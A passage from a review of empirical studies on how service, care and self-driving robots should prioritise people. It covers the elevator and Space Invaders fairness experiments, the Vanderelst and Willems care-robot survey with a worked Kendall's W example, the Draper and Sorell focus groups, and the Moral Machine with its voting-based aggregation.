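Asking helped in every group, although the rise from 34 to 50 percent could be due to chance. The effect of expectations is clearest in the two groups where the robot made an appeal and then went first. Willingness was 83 percent among people who had read that the robot might not give way, and 62 percent among those who had read that it would. Babel and colleagues infer that people may need to start seeing service robots as equals, especially when a robot is carrying something like urgent medication. But people may also give way because they expect the robot to go first regardless, which would not mean they think it deserves to.

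The researchers also measured acceptance, trust, perceived politeness and power, and reactance, which is the anger and resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose. On average, the robot's conduct had small effects. Calculations from the published test statistics show that whether the robot made an appeal or gave a command accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in acceptance and 6 percent in perceived politeness. Whether the robot went first accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in acceptance and 9 percent in how powerful it seemed.

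People who had wanted the elevator reacted much more strongly than these averages suggest. When a robot that was supposed to wait made an appeal and then went first, acceptance averaged −1.20 among people who had chosen to go first and 0.42 among those who had let it go. Their reactance scores were 5.60 and 2.43, respectively. The command produced a similar gap. Part of this gap may have existed beforehand, since people who dislike robots are probably less willing to give way to them. Still, a hospital that looked only at average approval could easily miss how strongly the people who lost their place objected.

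Willingness and acceptance can also differ because researchers measure them at different times. In the baseline trial, participants liked the robot less if it broke its promise to wait, but were just as willing to let it go first. They had made that choice before they saw the robot break its promise, so the two groups had no reason to choose differently. Babel and colleagues nevertheless interpret the result as evidence that a broken promise reduces acceptance but not compliance. A better test would ask participants to choose again at the next elevator.

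In three of the six groups, participants said they would have been more willing to give way to a human courier than to the robot. When the robot made an appeal and then waited, for instance, 86 percent said they would give way to a human and 68 percent to the robot. However, they saw the robot on video and only imagined the human. They also knew nothing about the customer except that the food was getting cold, so the experiment can't show whether people would wait more willingly for a robot serving somebody who is ill or frail, as a priority grade would require.

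Babel and colleagues acknowledge that spending half a minute in front of a screen differs from standing beside a large machine. They also want safeguards for older people and anyone who can't stand for long, and suggest people should always be free to refuse.

### Giving way in hallways and on sidewalks

A larger survey found that a person's condition can matter when a robot is in the way. For *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019), Li, Milani and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States and 435 in China about household robots. In one scenario, a robot that has learned to keep to the right meets someone walking towards it on the same side of a hallway.

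Both samples preferred the robot to move aside for the person, even though the person was breaking the rule. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans rated moving aside 5.61 and staying on the right 2.65, while Chinese respondents rated them 4.64 and 3.34. The difference between the samples may not be purely cultural, because the Chinese respondents were about ten years younger on average and more of them were women.

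Respondents in both countries objected more to the robot holding its course when the person was elderly or disabled. Li and colleagues could detect this because people rated every option separately. Such a difference would not have shown up in the elevator pilot's top choices, since a behaviour can become much less acceptable without changing rank.

On real sidewalks, people seem to do the opposite of what these respondents wanted. *Is Robot Labor Labor? (2026)* reports field observations in which pedestrians usually stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction for delivery robots, while the robots kept going and honked or asked to be let through. One robot honked repeatedly at a person who was handing out leaflets and absorbed in a phone, but silently went around a barking dog. People who move out of the way of a honking robot may not agree that it should go first, so an operator can't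 treat a clear path as approval.

### When a robot helps someone else more

In *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot*, Claure, Narcomey and colleagues (2026) used the video game Space Invaders to measure how people react when a robot gives somebody else more help. In their first experiment, 40 people each competed against a robot while another robot, Nao, shot aliens for one side or the other. The participants then watched a recording of each round and, at three points, rated how fair Nao's support towards them was on a scale from 1 to 5.

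Equal help received an average rating of 3.35. When Nao favoured one side during the first minute, the rating fell from 2.88 to 1.92 and recovered only to 2.22 after a minute of equal help. When Nao favoured one side during the second minute, the rating fell from 3.25 to 1.82. A robot that makes somebody wait and then treats everyone equally may therefore still seem unfair.

Players who received the extra help did not rate Nao as significantly fairer than players who lost out did. That could mean people dislike favouritism even when they benefit, but there were only about 20 players in each group and the disadvantaged rival was a robot. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the experiment, found that feeling worse off and believing the robot had done something morally wrong helped to predict the ratings. A person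 who has to wait might report a loss without thinking the robot did wrong, so researchers should ask about both.

In the second experiment, 36 pairs of people played side by side. Each person could win a $2 bonus by reaching a target score, and a robot announced how it would divide its help. Under rules that favoured one player without a reason, the average fairness rating fell from 3.17 after two minutes to 2.38 at the end, when players knew whether they had won the bonus. Among people who had expected even-handed treatment, the final ratings averaged 2.11 under a biased rule and 3.85 under an unbiased one. A rule can therefore seem more acceptable to people before they know how it affected them than it does afterwards.

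A robot can also treat people unequally without any announced rule. In *Beyond Attention* (Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a robot led group interviews with 35 participants in total. People who received less of its attention felt more excluded, and those who felt excluded reported worse moods. Where people stood was the main predictor of exclusion, while gender and height had no significant effect. A robot can thus give someone lower priority because of where its sensors point, even if every grade in its software is fair.

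The rule in the Space Invaders experiments most relevant to priority grades helped whichever player was behind by at least 50 points. This resembles giving precedence to the person in greater need. Claure and colleagues classed the rule as unbiased and combined its results with those for equal help. The published averages therefore don't show whether players who got less help because they were ahead thought the robot was fair.

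## A care robot whose rules came from public rankings

The elevator pilot study based its robot's rules on the top choices of eight people, even when the margin was narrow. Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems asked a much larger group about a care robot, and checked whether people agreed enough to justify any rules before setting them.

In their scenario, a robot looks after Annie at home and reminds her to take her medicine. One day she refuses. If the robot accepts this, her health may suffer. If it presses her, it limits her autonomy, and if it tells somebody, she loses some privacy. The conflict is between different things Annie is owed, since nobody else is waiting for the robot. But the robot's designers, like anyone who sets priority grades, must turn people's views on competing claims into something a machine can follow.

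In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), Vanderelst and Willems explained in advance how they would interpret the answers. If most people agreed, it might be possible to design a robot whose ethical behaviour everyone could accept. If the answers varied widely, robots might need "substantial tuning by the user" before being used. The results, published in 2020, fell between these two outcomes.

### What the respondents did

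The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Vanderelst and Willems kept 223 of the 304 who finished, dropping anyone who failed a check question, seemed to be outside the United States or shared an internet address with another respondent.

Respondents first ranked two lists of robot actions, one by how much each action violates a patient's privacy and the other by how much it violates her autonomy.

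| Privacy list | Autonomy list |
|---|---|
| Take no action | Accept the patient's decision |
| Note the refusal in a private record, for emergencies only | Repeat the request |
| Text a trusted person chosen by the patient | Refuse other orders until she takes the medicine |
| Text her doctor | Take away television, internet and radio until she takes it |
| Text a list of people chosen by the doctor | Restrict where she can move until she takes it |
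| Text a list of people who asked to hear of problems | Restrain her and give the medicine by force |

Respondents then read eight versions of the story, each with a different illness that Annie would develop without the medicine. For each version, they marked which of the 12 actions were permissible, for a total of 96 combinations.

Vanderelst and Willems varied severity by choosing eight illnesses according to their published disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. The mildest were slightly impaired vision (0.003) and mild anxiety (0.030). Neck pain and diarrhea, both in severe form, came next at 0.229 and 0.247, followed by migraine at 0.441. The three worst were acute schizophrenia (0.778), severe depression (0.658) and severe Parkinson's disease (0.574). Respondents read a plain description of each illness. The weights came from web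 surveys in four European countries, so the measure of Annie's need also rested on public judgement.

### How Kendall's W measures agreement

Vanderelst and Willems measured agreement on the two rankings with Kendall's W, a statistic that dates from 1939. Suppose m people each rank n items. Adding up the ranks that each item receives gives it a total, R. If people agree, some items collect low totals and others high ones. If their rankings cancel out, the totals are all about the same. W measures how far apart the totals are:

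S = Σ (R − R̄)², where R̄ = m(n + 1)/2 is the average total

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Dividing S by its largest possible value, m²(n³ − n)/12, keeps W between 0 and 1. W = 1 means that everyone ranked the items in the same order.

Here is an invented example with three raters and four of the privacy actions, where 1 is the mildest violation.

| Action | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
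| Keep a private record | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Text a trusted person | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Text the doctor | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Text the doctor's list | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The average total is 7.5, so S = 3.5² + 1.5² + 1.5² + 3.5² = 29. W is then 12 × 29 / (9 × 60), or about 0.64.

W is closely related to Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (one is the reverse of the other) to 1 (they are identical). In the example, raters 1 and 2 correlate at 0.8, raters 1 and 3 at 0.6, and raters 2 and 3 at 0. The average is 0.47, which also follows from W:

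average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1) = (3 × 0.64 − 1) / 2 ≈ 0.47

W is therefore well above the average correlation when there are only three raters, but almost equal to it when there are 223. A W of 0.64 from a large survey indicates much closer agreement than the same figure from a panel of three, so the two need to be converted to average correlations before they are compared.

### How much the respondents agreed

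W was 0.37 for the privacy list and 0.64 for the autonomy list. Vanderelst and Willems call both values mediocre. Two respondents picked at random would typically place the same privacy action 1.9 places apart (the root mean square gap) on a list of six. For autonomy, the gap is 1.5 places. Two people who ordered the list at random would typically differ by 2.4 places, so the privacy rankings were closer to random than to full agreement.

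The autonomy score (W = 0.64) may overstate how much respondents agreed, because the list runs from accepting Annie's decision to holding her down. If everyone put those two at opposite ends and ordered the other four at random, W would still be about 0.71. The score is therefore not evidence that people agreed about refusing orders, switching off the television or blocking a doorway, which are the choices a designer would need help with.

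A low W is also ambiguous. The privacy list contains two similar actions, texting people the doctor chose and texting people who asked to be told. Someone who sees no difference between them must still put one first, and W counts that arbitrary choice as disagreement. W also falls to 0 when half the raters give one order and the other half give its exact reverse. Those are two united camps, but the statistic does not distinguish them from a crowd with no opinion. (W needs rankings. Grades from 1 to 5 call for other measures.)

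### From the answers to five rules

The permissibility answers were more useful. On about half of the 96 combinations, more than 75 percent of respondents gave the same answer, either that the action was permissible or that it was not. Vanderelst and Willems took the role of the robot's developers and drew five rules from the areas of agreement:

1. Always repeat the request to take the medicine.
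2. Never restrain the patient.
3. Always take some action if the patient has acute schizophrenia.
4. For a severe condition, record the refusal and inform the doctor, a trusted person or both.
5. Never constrain the autonomy of a patient with a less severe condition.

The robot's rules vary with the severity of the illness because respondents' answers did. According to the study's regression, respondents accepted on average 45 percent of the privacy actions for the mildest illness and 67 percent for the most severe. For the autonomy actions, acceptance rose only from 32 to 43 percent. People seem more willing to let a robot tell others about a serious illness than to let it coerce the patient, although the difference between the two increases narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

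Vanderelst and Willems also tested whether people disagreed about what was permissible only because they disagreed about which actions were most invasive. They regrouped the answers by each respondent's own ranking, treating actions with the same rank as equivalent. Agreement did not improve. Two people can evidently rank the actions identically and still disagree about which ones are permissible, so a shared ranking of needs may not be enough to produce a working rule.

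Some of the five rules go further than the answers justify. Respondents said what the robot *may* do, which is enough to support a prohibition. If nearly everyone says that restraint is impermissible, the robot should not restrain. But "always repeat the request" is a duty, and people who find one repetition acceptable have not said that it is required, or that a tenth would be fine. The fourth rule has the same problem, because respondents allowed the robot to text Annie's doctor but did not say that they wanted it to do so every time.

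The rules also leave gaps. The fourth rule covers the three most severe illnesses and the fifth covers the four least severe, so neither covers migraine, which ranks between the two groups.

| If Annie risks | Settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four mildest illnesses | Repeat the request; do not restrain her, confine her or take away entertainment | Whether to record her refusal or tell anyone |
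| Migraine | Repeat the request; do not restrain her | Nearly everything else |
| One of the three most severe illnesses | Repeat the request; record the refusal; tell her doctor, a trusted person or both; do not restrain her | Whether to text a wider list, take away entertainment or confine her |

Another gap concerns refusing Annie's other orders. The fifth rule appears to forbid this for mild illnesses, but Vanderelst and Willems do not include it among the actions they cite as evidence for that rule.

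### Why 75 percent?

Vanderelst and Willems wanted rules that were "(quasi-)unanimously accepted", but their threshold was 75 percent agreement, which is far from unanimous. On a yes-or-no question, the majority's share is always at least 50 percent, so 75 percent is only halfway between an even split and full agreement. They don't explain why they chose 75 percent or report the percentage for any of the five rules, so readers can't tell which rules would meet a 90 percent threshold.

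As many as 55 of the 223 respondents could reject an action that still passed. Even if the 223 had been a random sample, an observed 75 percent would be compatible with about 69 to 81 percent in the population. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for good care* cites a representative survey in which three quarters of the German public approved of a robot that reminds people to take their medication, eat or drink. Whether a rule based on that result passed would depend on how the figure was rounded.

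A single threshold also treats every mistake as equally bad. Annie would be annoyed if the robot wrongly repeated a request, but she may panic or fall if it wrongly locks her in a room. It would make sense to require far more agreement to let a robot confine someone than to forbid it from doing so. Even full agreement might not justify a rule, but a developer who relies on agreement should at least choose the level before seeing the answers and state what harm each kind of error would do.

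### Who was missing

In their call on Robohub, Vanderelst and Willems wanted to hear from patients, families, caregivers and health professionals. Their respondents were 19 to 67 years old, with a median age of 34, and few worked in health care. They do not report how many respondents had ever depended on a carer or looked after a sick relative. With a threshold of 75 percent, any group making up less than a quarter of the sample can object unanimously and still be outvoted, and patients may well have been such a group.

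A bigger online survey might not reach care home residents either. For *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, because they thought it neither practical nor ethical to give older people long, taxing questionnaires. Most residents reacted with aversion or fear to a story in which a robot nurse medicates a patient by force, and many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. Residents who needed the most care were slightly less alarmed, but they supposed that they would get used to anything, which is a poor reason to count their answers as approval.

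These interviews and the experiments that accompanied them support the rule against restraint. In one experiment, 135 visitors to a Finnish library read about a human or robot nurse whom a doctor had ordered to medicate an unwilling patient. They judged a robot that obeyed about one point more harshly than a human who did, on a seven-point scale, but judged the two alike when the nurse respected the patient's refusal. Some care-home residents gave as a reason that a human nurse could at least ask the doctor what the order meant and explain it to the patient. Vanderelst and Willems asked only about a robot, so their results can't show which of the five rules people would also apply to a human carer.

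### What to do in the disputed half

Respondents disagreed most over some of the hardest cases. They split on whether the robot could take away Annie's entertainment or confine her when she risked acute schizophrenia, severe depression or severe Parkinson's disease. Jenkins and Draper (2015) conclude that short-term limits on older people's autonomy can be acceptable if they protect it in the longer term. That argument might favour confining Annie until she takes a drug that would prevent a psychotic episode, but the survey showed no majority large enough for a developer to rely on.

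Vanderelst and Willems suggest asking more detailed questions about such cases. They think respondents may have disagreed partly because the story left out so many details, and they expect more agreement about an actual robot in a particular setting. One such detail is who owns the robot, which made a significant difference to the answers in a poll reported by Robohub. The poll had 325 responses and asked about patients who order a care robot to bring them things that are bad for them, including a stroke patient who wants junk food. If some respondents pictured Annie's own robot and others a hospital's, that could explain some of their disagreement.

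But more detail won't necessarily produce agreement. It may only show that people disagree for good reasons, and Vanderelst and Willems did not test their expectation. In the meantime the robot needs a default. It could choose the least intrusive remaining option and call a human, or follow instructions that Annie gave when she was well. Following her instructions would be the "tuning by the user" that Vanderelst and Willems foresaw in 2016. It would resemble the personal profiles of the airport and mall robots, but with Annie there is an added difficulty, because her wishes during a severe depression may differ from the ones she recorded beforehand.

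### The case for asking the public

Vanderelst and Willems compare their survey method with two alternatives. Rules derived from moral theories such as utilitarianism have so far been too vague or inconsistent to program. Rules that a machine learns from data can reproduce the biases in that data, and even the machine's developers may not understand them. Vanderelst and Willems argue that a survey is more transparent because developers write each rule down before they program it, and more legitimate because it resembles the way a society reaches consensus on its norms. Each survey response typically costs less than a dollar, and collecting the data usually takes less than a day.

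The claim of transparency is convincing. Anyone can read the fifth rule, notice that it leaves out migraine and ask for a correction, which would be much harder with a trained neural network. The case for legitimacy is weaker because the survey reached few of the people the robot would serve. Vanderelst and Willems also wrote all 12 actions themselves, so respondents could accept or reject these but not propose better ones.

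### What older people and carers said when they could talk

With partners in ACCOMPANY, a European project to develop a home robot for older people, Draper and Sorell held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The 123 participants were older people, informal carers such as relatives, and paid carers.

Draper and Sorell had already argued that six values should guide such a robot: autonomy, safety, enablement (regaining everyday abilities), independence, privacy and social connectedness. They thought autonomy should prevail when these conflicted. They described four people in difficult situations to participants, without revealing the list or the order, and looked for the order implied by what participants said.

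One of the four, Louis, is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but he once lay on the floor for hours. His daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them whenever he falls, and he refuses. Participants mostly put autonomy above the other values, but in this case the predominant view in every group was that the robot should summon help whatever Louis wanted. As a compromise, many proposed that the robot wait before raising the alarm, and one paid carer suggested ten minutes. Louis could adjust the delay within limits and perhaps choose whom to alert, but he could not turn the alarm off.

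Respondents to the Annie survey could not have given that answer, because a delay was not on the list. The groups also suggested a limit to the rule that the robot should always repeat its request. In another story, Marie's robot prompts her several times a day to walk on her ulcerated leg. Some participants valued the robot's persistence, but others feared it would wear her down until she gave in, which they considered coercion. They also worried that she might become dehydrated if the robot refused to fetch water until she went to the kitchen herself. This risk is a practical argument against letting the robot refuse other orders, the action on which the five rules are least clear.

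The three groups approached conflict differently. Older people looked for a compromise and, if they could find none, tended to think their own wishes should prevail. Relatives relied on persuasion and paid carers on negotiation, with less willingness to give way. Carers also expected older people to have trouble accepting a robot, but this was not always true of the older participants, who did not object to its presence. A hospital that asked only nurses and families would therefore misjudge what patients think.

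Some participants also assumed that the user had agreed in advance to what the robot would do, and held the user to that agreement. Draper and Sorell therefore recommend explaining the robot's abilities, discussing which of them the person wants, allowing a trial period and settling who may see the data. For Annie, such an agreement could cover whether the robot may text her doctor, which the survey left open for mild illnesses.

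The evidence that autonomy comes first is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Draper and Sorell wrote the stories to bring out conflicts between their six values, then searched the English transcripts for those same values. They acknowledge that their choice of stories almost certainly biased the results, and that other stories might have revealed other values. They also chose not to count opinions, so we can't tell whether 60 or 95 percent of participants supported the exception for falls.

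The survey is better suited to showing how approval of one action changes from neck pain to schizophrenia, and where a population is evenly divided. It can't show the reasons for these differences, or what the dissenters would accept instead. A developer could use focus groups to find the options and a survey to count support for them. Draper and Sorell call for quantitative research to follow up their work.

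Neither study covered who should go first when several people need the robot. Annie's story involves only one patient, and Draper and Sorell left out homes with more than one user. The closest comment came from a paid carer in France, who said clients complain that she is late. She asks them whether they would want her to leave after half an hour because somebody else was waiting, if something had happened to them. She said they tend to calm down after that.

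## Mass public surveys on whom to save first

The largest survey about whom a machine should put first is the Moral Machine, an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Somebody will die whichever way the car goes, and the player chooses who. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made between June 2016 and December 2017.

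Deciding who waits for a wheelchair is much less serious for a robot than deciding whom to save first. But anyone setting priority grades will have to work out how much one characteristic counts when people differ in several ways at once, and the researchers had to solve the same problem.

### How the game isolates one characteristic

Each dilemma shows two groups of one to five characters. The game has 20 types of character, including a girl, an elderly man, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. One group dies if the car stays on course and the other dies if it swerves.

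Each session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: young or elderly, male or female, fit or large, high or low status, human or pet, and more or fewer lives. The remaining dilemma is entirely random. In the other 12, the survey also randomizes which group survives if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

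This makes about 26 million possible dilemmas, far more than anyone could answer. Random variation gets around the problem. Young characters are in the car as often as elderly ones, and they jaywalk as often, so if players spare the young more often over millions of choices, age must be the reason. Awad and colleagues call the difference an average marginal component effect:

effect of age = P(spared | young) − P(spared | elderly)

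The effect of age was 0.49, which is the difference between the probability of sparing the young and that of sparing the elderly. One of the two groups always survives, so players spared the young about 74.5 percent of the time and the elderly about 25.5 percent.

The figure of 0.49 is an average over situations and over people, not a priority grade. It could arise if players spared the young 90 percent of the time when the elderly were jaywalking and 59 percent when the young were. It could also mean that nearly everyone leaned towards the young, or that 49 percent of players always spared them and the other 51 percent ignored age. A robot's designer would need to know which of these patterns produced the average.

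The size of an effect also depends on which characters are compared. Players' probability of sparing a girl was 0.15 higher than their probability of sparing an adult man or woman. This difference was much smaller than the one between young and elderly characters.

### What the players preferred

Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They moderately preferred to spare people who were crossing legally. They had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. The four characters they spared most were a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They spared criminals less often than dogs, which transport researcher Noah Goodall cites in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* as an example of an unethical preference.

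Of the players, 492,921 answered a survey about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. These characteristics made little difference to their choices, and none reversed a preference. Men and women both favoured female characters, for example, though women did so more strongly.

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 players and used a clustering program to group those with similar preferences. It produced three clusters:

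- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preferences for young and high-status characters were much weaker here.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. Players here favoured the young, the high-status, women and the fit more strongly, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

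The pattern fits other evidence about these countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its players' choices tended to differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Players in countries with greater economic inequality also treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

The figures for small countries are imprecise. If 100 players complete one session each, they compare young and elderly characters only 200 times, which leaves a margin of error of about 0.12 on the age effect. The worldwide figure has a standard error of 0.0008.

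Anyone turning country scores into grades should also check what zero means. The Moral Machine's website rescales each preference so that the country where it is weakest scores 0 and the country where it is strongest scores 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) gives Japan's score for sparing more lives as 0 and the United States' as 0.68. Japanese players still preferred to save the larger group, but less strongly than players in the other 116 countries. A robot that used these scores as grades would ignore the number of lives at stake in Japan.

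### From 18 million choices to one decision

The game's results show players' average preferences, but a car would have to decide what to do in a particular crash. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 players to build a program that makes such decisions. They intended it as a last resort, for cases where the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. The program works in four steps.

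1. **Collect comparisons.** Each player, or "voter", chose between pairs of outcomes, about 14 pairs on average. The program describes an outcome with 23 features: how many there are of each of the 20 character types, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
2. **Fit a model to each voter.** The program gives each feature a weight, multiplies the features by their weights and adds up the results to get a score for the outcome. It then searches for the weights that make the voter's actual choices most likely.
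3. **Summarise the voters in one model.** The program averages each weight over all voters. It does this in advance because a car has only a split second to decide and cannot consult 1.3 million models.
4. **Apply a voting rule.** In a new case, the program uses the averaged weights to score the possible outcomes and picks the highest.

The second step allows for some inconsistency in each voter:

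P(voter chooses A over B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, used here to convert a difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the voter is equally likely to choose either outcome. The voter chooses A 69 percent of the time if A's score is higher by 0.5, and 84 percent of the time if it is higher by 1.

The fourth step picks the highest-scoring outcome without counting votes. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, with a summary model of this type, this outcome would win or tie for first under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. Most common voting rules meet these conditions, so the program doesn't need to choose between them.

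The proof applies only after the third step has merged the voters, and merging them can change the winner because averaging gives more influence to people with extreme weights. Suppose two voters score A above B by 1 point and a third scores B above A by 3. The program picks B, which is ahead by a third of a point on average. But if each voter's model were used separately, it would predict 84 percent support for A from each of the first two voters and almost none from the third. A would then win with an average of 56 percent.

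Noothigattu and colleagues used 3,000 cases to compare the summary model's choice with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. A Borda count awards points by rank. The two matched in 98.2 percent of cases with two possible outcomes and 95.1 percent of cases with ten. Merging the voters' models therefore changes few choices, but these percentages do not measure how well the program predicts what real people would choose.

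They tested the individual models on invented voters whose true weights they knew. With ten features, the fitted models picked the right winner among five outcomes 84.3 percent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 percent after 100. With 20 features and 30 comparisons, accuracy fell to 74.6 percent. The real players supplied only about 14 comparisons each for 23 features, so their individual models are probably less accurate.

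Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 answers per player may be too few, and that some players may have been poorly informed or hasty, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out when they combine the voters. That is reasonable for random slips, but combining voters would not remove a bias that many players share. They could have tested the model by holding back a few of each player's answers and checking whether it predicted them. They report that Kim and colleagues later predicted players' choices more accurately by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, which lets other players' answers help fill the gaps in one player's record.

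Asking fewer people more questions may suit a hospital better. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a version of their system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that must decide which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90 percent of the time. Unlike people playing a game about car crashes, these voters knew the work and had to live with the decisions.

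In both versions, somebody still has to choose the features. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that gender and profession perhaps should not affect a decision about who dies. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* re-analyses the answers of 51,122 players who each completed all 13 dilemmas. It leaves out gender, fitness and social status because the moral theories it examines do not distinguish between people on those grounds.

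The scores also add up in the same questionable way as Alice's grades for the mall robot. Three girls count exactly three times as much as one, and a girl's weight is the same whether or not she is jaywalking. Noothigattu and colleagues chose this simple form partly because it let them fit more than a million models, and they say a more complex one would need new methods.

### Who played the game

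The players were self-selected. Most of those who gave their details were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and 27 percent were women. Awad and colleagues checked whether this affected the results by reweighting the American players to match the US population on gender, age, income and education. The order and direction of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference between passengers and pedestrians.

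Reweighting gives more influence to the few older people who played, but they may think differently from older people who would never visit such a website. Awad and colleagues say their sample is arguably close to the tech-savvy people who will adopt driverless cars first. That gives a carmaker some reason to rely on the sample, but a hospital has less, because many of the people waiting for its robot will be old or ill.

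The game also cannot show how many players would reverse their choices a month later, because it has 26 million possible dilemmas and hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

### What happens when people can choose equality

The players had to save one group or the other, so they could not say that the car should ignore age or gender, which Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had recommended. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to test whether this mattered. They asked a separate question about each characteristic and gave some participants, chosen at random, a third option of treating both lives equally.

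When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 percent saved women, but 97.9 percent chose equal treatment when they could. About 80 percent chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more or fewer lives.

The Moral Machine team objected to the wording in Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to*... 

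The word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third, which makes equality sound better. The third option could equally well have described the car as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a second study, with 843 Americans, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the characteristic. Most people still wanted it to ignore gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent now wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law. As Awad and colleagues point out, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

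They also had unpublished data from the game. After their 13 decisions, players could set a slider for each characteristic, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 who moved at least one slider, the most common setting for age still favoured the young, while the most common setting for gender and fitness was equality. The sliders clearly differed from the dilemmas only on social status, where players had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to equality.

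The number of slider answers makes them look like stronger evidence than they are. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the player's preference, which may have pulled the answer towards that estimate, and no label marked the midpoint as equality. Awad and colleagues partly address the first problem by showing that the pattern also holds among players who moved the relevant slider.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Someone can want a car to ignore age and still save the child if forced to choose. This suggests that surveys for priority grades should ask whether a characteristic should count at all before asking how much. Grades from a survey that skips the first question could rank executives above homeless people, which the players themselves appear to reject.

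Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should not influence the choice of whom to save. An impartial car would still need a way to choose. It could choose at random, alternate between swerving and staying on course, or always stay on course.

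Paulo and colleagues offered impartial rules, such as staying on course or choosing at random, as a third option in dilemmas about age, status and gender. Participants mainly preferred impartiality, and they found staying on course the most attractive way to achieve it, ahead of random choice. For a service robot, the closest equivalent to staying on course might be to finish the current task before starting another, although people may feel differently about a robot that ignores an urgent request than about a car that doesn't swerve.

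### Uncertain injuries and uncertain identities

The Moral Machine assumes certainty about who everyone is and who will die. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic. This limitation matters even more for a robot, which may have to guess whether somebody is ill and how much harm a delay would do.

In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) studied dilemmas in which people risked injury instead of facing certain death. In four experiments, participants programmed a car to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most saved the pedestrians, but the level of risk affected their choices. People who grade "elderly" or "injured" without knowing the risk may therefore grade them differently in a real case.

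### How recent studies use the old answers

Other recent studies have mostly reused the Moral Machine's material for new purposes. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, a laboratory study from 2025, showed people the original pictures and then a decision by an AI that either matched or contradicted their own. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the same nine effects for each language model and measures how far they are from those of the human players.

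This kind of score measures how closely a model matches the players' choices. A model that ignored social status would score lower, even though most players seem to want status ignored when they are given the option to say so.

Ng and Kasneci apply the data to robots. They change "whom to spare" to "whom to assist first" and put the new dilemmas to four language models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. In one dilemma, a hotel robot can evacuate either three wheelchair users or one. In another, a chief executive and a homeless patient need the same rehabilitation session. Across 57,600 decisions, the models reflected the differences between countries poorly, and their calibration was nearly twice as strong in the Western languages as in Chinese and Japanese.

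Ng and Kasneci assume that countries which favour the young more strongly in crashes will also do so when a robot hands out help. They do not make the stronger claim that deaths and delays are morally equivalent. But they did not ask people the robot questions, so it is unclear whether a model that departs from the Moral Machine's pattern also departs from what people in Japan want from a hotel robot.

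### A survey about rescue robots

One project, *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Social Robots* at California State University, Fullerton, does ask people about robots directly. The online survey is by JeeLoo Liu, a philosopher, and Yu Bai, a computer engineer, who want to use the answers to train robots that make ethical decisions.

The survey has four sets of 15 questions, on assisted suicide, honesty, rescue, and disaster robots that may have to disobey orders. The rescue questions are about whom a robot should save first when several lives are at stake. The possible criteria include gender, age, social status, merit, the number of people, and each victim's chance of survival. Adding the chance of survival is useful because the Moral Machine left out uncertainty about who would live.

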